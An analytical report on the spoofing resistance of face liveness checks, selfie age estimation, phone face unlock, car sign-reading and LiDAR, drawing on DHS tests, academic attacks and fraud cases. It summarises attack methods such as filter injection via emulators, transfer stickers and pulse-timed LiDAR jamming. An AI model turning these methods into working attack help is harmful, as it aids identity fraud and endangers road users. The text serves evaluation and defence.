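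Genuine customers can also fail the document check or the face match. DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of spoofing detector, face matcher and document checker. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, according to SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026), and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. (SAIC sells such testing, so it has an interest in concluding that buyers need more of it.) Three independent checks that each accept 77% of genuine users would together accept about 46%, so a combination can score this low without any one step being terrible.

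### Low light and automatic capture

Howard and colleagues, who work for SAIC and DHS, ran a separate test in September 2024 to measure how passive systems perform without a photographer's help. They collected selfies from 634 paid volunteers on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, then ran the pictures through nine commercial detectors. The vendors had set their detectors to target a BPCER of 1%. Customers were already using eight of the nine products.

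The volunteers took selfies in up to three settings: office light with staff help, near-darkness with staff help, and an app that took the picture automatically. The table gives the BPCER on whichever phone was worst for that system and setting:

| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
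| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Systems below 3% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

In low light, System C rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. Testing only in good light would have found no flaws, and low-light tests on the Galaxy alone would have missed most of the problem.

The group also fitted a statistical model to all the results. In this model, a typical system that rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light rejects 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor. The effect of automatic capture is less certain than that of low light, because the lamps in the automatic-capture tests also had a warmer colour and shone more directly on the face.

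This test included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether darkness also helps a fraudster. But Howard and colleagues warn of an indirect risk. Most people who use an identity check are honest, so an operator who gets many complaints may loosen the detector's threshold until it accepts these users. The looser threshold then applies to attacks too, including those made in good light.

### Results of the 2025 rally

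The rally tested six active and twelve passive systems with 645 volunteers and the same three phone models. DHS raised the BPCER limit to 5% and must have raised the APCER limit too, since a system with an APCER of 3.3% met it. DHS also set stricter "goals" beyond these minimum requirements. According to Incode's account of its own results, the published APCER is the rate for the single worst type of attack in a system's worst class.

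Eight of the twelve passive systems met the threshold for genuine users (BPCER), but only Paravision's P9 also met the threshold for attacks (APCER), according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. P9's APCER was 1.7%. Paravision puts the next-best passive system's rate at eight times that, or about 13–14%. Three of the six active systems met the APCER threshold and two met the BPCER threshold, but only Idemia Public Security's A5 met both.

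The active entry A2, from Identy.io, was the only one of the 18 systems to let no attack through. Its average transaction took about 18 seconds, and 96.3% of users were satisfied, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. But it rejected about 6% of genuine users on iPhones and so missed the BPCER threshold. On Android it rejected 3.4%, according to the company's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). The release describes the detection as entirely passive, with no gestures. In the rally, "active" therefore referred to testing with live users and did not necessarily mean the user had to do anything.

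Two entries from Aware show that a system that stops elaborate attacks may not stop simple ones. Its passive system, P2, blocked every Class C attack, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, but missed the APCER threshold, so it must have accepted too many of the easier attacks in Class A or B. Aware's active system, A1, blocked every attack in Classes A and B, but the other published results imply that it also missed the threshold, so some Class C attacks must have succeeded. A certificate for only one level of difficulty might not have revealed either problem.

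Results also changed between the two series. Idemia's active system stopped every attack in 2024, but its 2025 entry accepted 3.3% of attacks of the worst type. Paravision's *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor* (2025) gives the company's earlier APCER as 3.3%, which fell to 1.7% in the later series. The products and the attacks may both have changed between the series, so these figures don't establish that either company's detector got better or worse.

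Small samples may explain some of the differences. DHS's figures are consistent with about 60 attacks of each type, since one success in 60 is 1.7%, two is 3.3% and eight is 13.3%. If that guess is right, Paravision's and Idemia's results differ by one successful attack, and the 95% upper bound on Paravision's true rate is 7.7%. Even for Identy.io, which had no successful attacks against it, the upper bound for a single type of attack would be 4.9%.

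### The same vendors' laboratory certificates

Four of the vendors that disclosed their rally entries also have letters on iBeta's public list or their own websites. The table lists one letter from each vendor next to a rally result. The laboratory BPCERs come from the vendors.

| Vendor | iBeta test | Laboratory result | Rally entry | Rally APCER, worst attack type | Rally BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
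| Identy.io | Level 2, October 2025, Face SDK 6.3.0 | APCER 0%, BPCER 0% | A2, active | 0% | 6% |
| Paravision | Level 2, December 2023, Liveness 1.2 | APCER 0%, BPCER 0% | P9, passive | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Idemia | Level 1, December 2019, SmartBioSdk 4.20.0 | Passed | A5, active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Incode | Level 3, February 2026, Deepsight 1.0 | APCER 0%, BPCER 0% | P1, passive | About 13–14% | Below 5% |

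Identy.io offers the closest comparison in time. The rally's spoofing phase began in August 2025, and iBeta (2025) tested the company's software in September and October. None of iBeta's 1,500 attacks succeeded, which matches the rally's result, but the results for genuine users differ. The software rejected 6% of them in the rally and none in iBeta's test, which made about 250 genuine presentations on each phone. If the software rejected 6% at random, the chance of no rejections on one phone would be roughly one in five million. More likely, the rally's users or conditions were harder. iBeta used an iPhone 15 and a Galaxy S20, neither of which was in the rally, and a few testers who present their own faces repeatedly are much less varied than the rally's 645 volunteers.

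Chance could explain more of Paravision's result. A type of attack that works 1.7% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing in all 150 of a laboratory's attempts. But Paravision's Level 2 letter covers a version from 2023, and the company had a newer one by the time of the rally. Liveness 2.0 passed the Level 3 test of another laboratory, Ingenium, in August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision biometric liveness detection reaches PAD Level 3 in Ingenium evaluation*. Matching either result to the rally would require knowing which version DHS tested.

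With Incode, the difference is far too large to be luck, since an attack that works 13% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 150 attempts. Incode says that the rally tested a fixed, earlier configuration and that it kept improving its models before the Level 3 test two to three months later. That may be true, but the Level 3 test used only three species of elaborate fake, and Incode hasn't said which type of attack got past its rally entry. If it was a cut-out photo or a screen, the Level 3 letter isn't evidence that the company has fixed the problem. During the rally, Incode's most recent letter on iBeta's list was a Level 2 letter from January 2023, for a product called Incode Omni 1.0.

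Idemia's letter is too old to support much of a comparison. iBeta (2019) tested an app, on one iPhone 8, that asked users to follow three dots with their head. The rally took place nearly six years later, and Idemia's more recent letters are for other hardware, such as its VisionPass door terminal. Idemia also passed a BixeLab test in 2026, but that test was for injection attacks, which neither DHS series included in its spoofing tests.

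Despite these gaps, the table is useful to a buyer. All four vendors had passed a laboratory test, but three still let some attacks through in the rally. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* recommends treating laboratory letters as a minimum and using the rally to choose between products. Paravision did well in the rally, so it benefits from this advice, but published error rates do let buyers compare products that have all passed a laboratory test.

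The table can't show how well certified products do in general, because vendors decide whether to reveal their code names and those with poor results have little reason to. Five companies have revealed theirs, which account for seven of the 18 rally entries. The other eleven include nine passive systems, all of which missed the APCER threshold. Some of their vendors may hold the same laboratory letters as Paravision or Identy.io, but only DHS and the vendors can check.

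## Products in service: independent attack tests and recorded fraud

The vendors in the DHS tests had applied to take part. Researchers and consumer groups have also attacked products already in public use. In a 2026 study of adult websites, cheap forgeries fooled every company's system for estimating visitors' ages from a selfie. But when another group tried published road-sign attacks on ordinary cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed.

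### Selfie age checks

Several European countries require adult websites to verify that visitors are over 18. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, examined 154 popular sites and identified 15 companies that supply the checks. Only 69 of the sites checked visitors from the UK, 38 checked those from France, 7 those from Germany and 4 those from Italy.

Ten of the 15 companies estimate age from a selfie. This check is easier to cheat than a bank's because there is no reference portrait to match. The attacker only has to look like any living adult, so the study mostly tested spoofing detectors.

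The group tried six kinds of forged media through three channels: a second screen in front of a phone's camera, injection through a phone emulator on a laptop, and injection through a rooted phone. A combination counted as a success if it worked within the first three attempts. The table shows how many of the ten companies each combination fooled:

| Forged media | Second screen | Emulator | Rooted phone | Any channel |
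|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Video-game character | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3D face model | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Recorded video | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Live deepfake | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Social-media filter | 4 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Any of these | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 |

The attacks succeeded in 89 of the 180 tests. Three companies failed all 18 of their tests, while three others failed only one or two.

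Filters fooled the most companies and take the least skill. A filter alters the user's own face in live video, so the face still moves and blinks naturally. However, the researchers were adults and, for ethical reasons, involved no minors, so every filtered face belonged to an adult. The result shows that nine companies accepted a doctored video, but not how often a filter would make a 15-year-old pass for 18. The tests with photos and recorded videos don't have this limitation, because a child could use the same material just as well.

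Five companies rejected every attack shown on the second screen. One company rejected every emulator feed and every filter, and only recorded videos and deepfakes on a rooted phone got past it. Two companies flash a random sequence of colours on the phone's display and look for the reflections on the user's face. No attack fooled either company on the second screen or the rooted phone, but a filter fooled both in the emulator, where the group controlled the live feed.

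Predictable instructions did little to stop attacks. One company always told users to turn their heads, and three always asked for the same changes of expression. These four companies account for 68 of the 89 successful attacks. They are also the four that accepted a still photo, which can't show movement, so their software apparently didn't check whether users had followed the instructions.

Four of the eight companies that accept identity documents accepted an obviously fake driving licence. One of the other four also rejected the researchers' genuine documents, probably because they weren't French, so its rejection of the fake is weak evidence that it can detect forgeries. Two companies compare the document with a selfie, and both detected the researchers' attempts to inject altered video at that step, though one of them had accepted injected video in its age estimation.

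Visitors can often avoid the check altogether, which a better spoofing detector would not prevent. Only one of the 154 sites blocked the two commercial VPNs that the group used to appear to be in another country, and only two applied their checks worldwide. Of 15 sites where the group could test shared accounts, 13 let two devices on different networks stream from one verified account at the same time.

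The study shows that these attacks can work, but not how often. An attack that succeeds on one try in five has a 49% chance of working at least once in three tries. Three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The group also didn't measure how often the companies reject honest adults. Because the paper doesn't identify which company had which result, readers can't compare the results with any laboratory certificates the companies hold.

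The checks collect faces and identity documents from millions of adults. Lavermicocca and colleagues argue that a check which is easy to bypass may not justify that loss of privacy, even if regulators only want to keep out children who come across these sites by accident or make little effort to get in. They contacted 37 companies and websites before publishing. Twelve acknowledged the findings and said they were fixing the problems or planned to, so some of these attacks may no longer work.

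### Face unlock on phones

Consumer groups have run a simpler test on phones by holding a printed photo of the owner up to the camera. In *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, the British group Which? reports fooling 133 of the 208 phones it has tested since October 2022 (64%). The share fooled was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Apple's Face ID, recent Google Pixels and Samsung's Galaxy S26 did better, although the previous year's Galaxy S25 failed.

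The Dutch Consumers' Association had similar results. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) covers 133 phones that the association had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale. A photo unlocked 92 of them (69%), up from 43% three years earlier, and some expensive phones failed too. The two groups may have tested many of the same models, so the Dutch figures may not be independent confirmation. Both groups also counted models rather than phones sold, so their figures don't show what share of people carry a phone that a photo can unlock.

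Not all makers of these phones present face unlock as secure. Samsung warns buyers that it is a convenience feature. On Android, banking apps and digital wallets no longer accept face unlock that relies on an ordinary flat image, according to Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers*. A thief with a photo of the owner could still read their messages and emails and use any app that stays logged in.

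Which?'s earlier article, *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo*, cites a voluntary European standard under which no more than one attempt in 50,000 should fool this kind of face unlock. This is probably a limit on the false accept rate, for which Android sets the same maximum, and so wouldn't cover photos. If it did, a laboratory would need about 150,000 attempts, all of them failing, to confirm it with 95% confidence.

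### Stickers on road signs

Many new cars read road signs with a camera and display them to the driver. Researchers have designed stickers and posters that make sign-reading software miss a sign or detect one that isn't there. Success rates on research models can be high, reaching 90% for the inconspicuous edge stickers in *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025). For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading US brands to test whether such attacks work on cars that people buy.

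One car could recognise stop signs, two could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, and the fourth could recognise both, which made five pairings of car and sign. The group rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign. They optimised each attack against two public models and then tested the cars with the resulting stickers, so these were transfer attacks. This gave 30 combinations of attack, model and pairing. The group drove past each sign three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

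Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. The published rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, hid a stop sign from one car on every run. Both successes were against that car, and neither of the successful attacks could hide a speed limit sign from it.

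### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, displayed a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign after 60 seconds, even when it had been displayed for only one second. These three cars keep a sign in memory until they pass its location, however long that takes.

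If a car stores each sign it detects, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to keep the car from detecting it throughout the approach, because one clear view is enough. Faking a sign is easier, because the car only has to detect the fake once.

Most earlier studies reported the average share of camera frames in which an attack worked. Suppose a sticker meant to hide a sign never works in the far half of the car's approach and always works in the near half. The average is 50%, but the attack fails because the car detects the sign in the far half and stores that detection. A fake sign with the same pattern of success always works, because the car detects it in the near half.

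The group's measure of success takes memory into account. Let *d* be the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, *v* its speed and *t* the time it needs to see a sign before remembering it. The car then has about *k* = *d*/(*vt*) chances to remember the sign. Divide the approach into *n* equal stretches, and let *f*ᵢ be the share of frames in stretch *i* in which the attack works. The estimated success rates for the whole approach are:

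Hiding a sign = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(*k*/*n*)

Faking a sign = 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)]^(*k*/*n*)

If an attack works in half the frames everywhere and the car has five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the success of the three attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) on research models, with printed stickers outdoors. The transfer figures are averages over six models that the attacker had not used.

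| Attack that hides a stop sign | White-box, average of frames | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, average of frames | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack can fail because it works poorly over a single range of distances. White-box FTE worked in 89% of frames in the last five metres, but in only 3% between 15 and 20 metres away. When the group used the SIB method to fake a stop sign instead of hiding one, the estimated success rate was 87.6% for the white-box attack and 64.2% for the transfer attack.

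The formulas treat the car's chances as independent, but a sticker that fools the software one second will probably fool it the next. The formulas may therefore understate how often hiding works and overstate how often faking works.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had it. Wang and colleagues present memory as one possible major factor, and they can't inspect the carmakers' software to look for others.

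The group drove at 5 mph for safety, and this low speed also favoured the cars. Suppose a sticker works in 90% of frames over 30 metres and the car needs one second to store a sign in memory. By the group's formula, the sticker hides the sign 24% of the time at 5 mph and 82% of the time at 35 mph, because the faster car has fewer chances to detect it. The 6.67% might therefore have been higher at normal speeds.

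The result also covers only attackers who never test their stickers on the target car. Someone who owned the same model of car could keep changing a sticker until it worked. The group didn't try fake signs on the cars, although its analysis suggests that these are the greater danger.

### LiDAR on newer sensors

Attackers can also fake or hide objects in LiDAR data, but here newer designs have made faking harder than hiding. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine sensors, because earlier research had concentrated on one old model, the VLP-16. Many newer sensors fire their pulses at slightly random times, and some give each pulse a "fingerprint" that its echo must match. Manufacturers added these features mainly to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another. The table shows how many false points the group could inject into seven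 of the sensors:

| Sensor | Relevant feature | False points |
|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 |
| VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 |
| L515 | Random timing | 321 |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 |
| XT32 | Fingerprint | 113 |

The number of false points a sensor registers is a poor measure of danger. The VLP-16 was the only sensor on which the attackers could arrange false points in the shape of a car or a person. The Horizon registered three times as many false points, but the attackers could not choose where they appeared.

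Hiding an object takes less precision. An attacker can flood the sensor with rapid pulses, which scatter the real points so that the detection software no longer recognises the object. Random timing doesn't prevent this, but fingerprints at first held the attack's success rate to 2.1% on one sensor.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later overcame that defence too, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by concentrating the pulses on the moments when the sensor was scanning the target. In stationary tests, this removed at least 96% of the points in the targeted area on two sensors with fingerprints.

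They also attacked a moving car from the roadside, starting about 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, a car with a Horizon sensor failed to detect a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until it was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed. The refined attack on a sensor with fingerprints worked every time down to 40 metres, but its success rate fell to 50% at 20 metres. In a separate test, a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware crashed into a mock parked car that the attack had hidden.

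The pedestrian tests used LiDAR-only software on a straight, flat private road, and the attackers knew the sensor's height. A robotaxi that also has cameras and radar might still have detected the pedestrian. Even so, the tests show that a feature that stops one attack can have almost no effect on another.

Research from 2026 is also split between faking and hiding. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that injects false points to make a vehicle misjudge its own position, and notes that random timing or fingerprints may limit it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) addresses hiding. It concludes that existing features can't reliably prevent missed pedestrians, and proposes reconstructing the lost points.

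More elaborate fingerprints would help, but they require more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a chip designed to use only the echoes of its own laser. Under its threat model, the attacker knows how the defence works but cannot predict the random settings for each shot.

### Recorded fraud

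Tests show what attackers could do. Fraud records show what some have done, although they seldom say which part of a system failed.

In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, issued an alert about deepfakes. FinCEN said that banks had been reporting more suspected cases since 2023 and that criminals had used generated documents, photos and videos to get past identity checks. Haider, who works for a company that sells identity checks, writes in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* that the warning signs include a customer using a third-party webcam plugin during a live check, and device or location data that doesn't fit the identity documents. FinCEN notes that a single warning sign doesn't prove fraud. It asks banks to include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in their reports so that it can group them. These reports record suspicions and can include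 attacks that a bank stopped.

Hong Kong police described a clearer case in February 2024. Fraudsters had used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. Deepfakes of the people on the cards had fooled face-recognition software at least 20 times. Chinese media reported in 2021 that prosecutors in Shanghai had charged two people who fooled the face check of a government tax system with animated photos. The pair had issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million).

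In another case that sounds similar, the document check failed instead. US prosecutors charged a New Jersey man who had claimed unemployment benefits in other people's names. He had passed checks by the identity company ID.me using forged driving licences that showed his own face, sometimes in a wig. His selfie was genuine and matched the licence, so the spoofing detector and the face matcher may both have worked correctly.

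The best-known failures of bank voice checks come from journalists' tests rather than criminal cases. In 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into the reporter's HSBC account on the eighth attempt by imitating his voice. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a cloned voice. Each test shows that an attack was possible, but one account is too few to estimate a success rate.

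In the most famous deepfake fraud, an employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues were deepfakes. The forgeries fooled a person rather than an automated check, so the case is not evidence of how well spoofing detectors or face matchers work. The same is true of scams that use cloned voices to persuade people to send money to a supposed relative.

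### Why fraud records don't give a failure rate

Fraud records rarely include the total number of attacks. The 144 in the Hong Kong figures are applications and registrations, not deepfake attempts, so 20 in 144 is not a success rate for the attacks. The police didn't say how many deepfakes the software had rejected.

Operators don't know how many attacks they missed. Suppose a bank blocks 290 attacks in a year and later discovers 10 that got through. Its apparent failure rate is 10 in 300, or 3.3%. If another 90 got through and nobody noticed, the true rate is 100 in 390, or 26%. A fraudster who invents a customer leaves no victim to complain, and the bank may write off an unpaid loan without learning that the borrower didn't exist. The count of blocked attacks is uncertain too, because the 290 may include honest customers whom the detector wrongly rejected.

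Companies that sell detection often publish growth figures instead. A tenfold rise in deepfake attacks could be from one in a million checks to ten in a million, or from 1% of checks to 10%. The rise may also come from the seller gaining customers or improving its detector. If last year's detector caught 10% of attacks and this year's catches 80%, the number of detected attacks rises eightfold even if the total number of attacks stays the same. Growth figures also leave out the attacks that the detector misses.

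Even an accurate count of fraud would partly reflect which banks criminals choose to attack. A bank with a weak detector may have little fraud because its accounts have low limits, and skilled attackers may prefer a bank with a better detector because its accounts are worth more. Comparing the two banks' losses would not show which detector is harder to fool.

An operator could better estimate its detector's failure rate by auditing a random sample of accepted customers. Suppose a bank accepts a million people in a year and blocks 2,000 genuine attacks. It re-examines 10,000 of the accepted customers and finds five forgeries. That suggests about 500 forgeries among the million, and a failure rate of 500 in 2,500, or 20%. With only five forgeries in the sample, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 34%. The estimate also assumes that the auditors recognise every forgery in the sample,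 even though each one fooled the detector.
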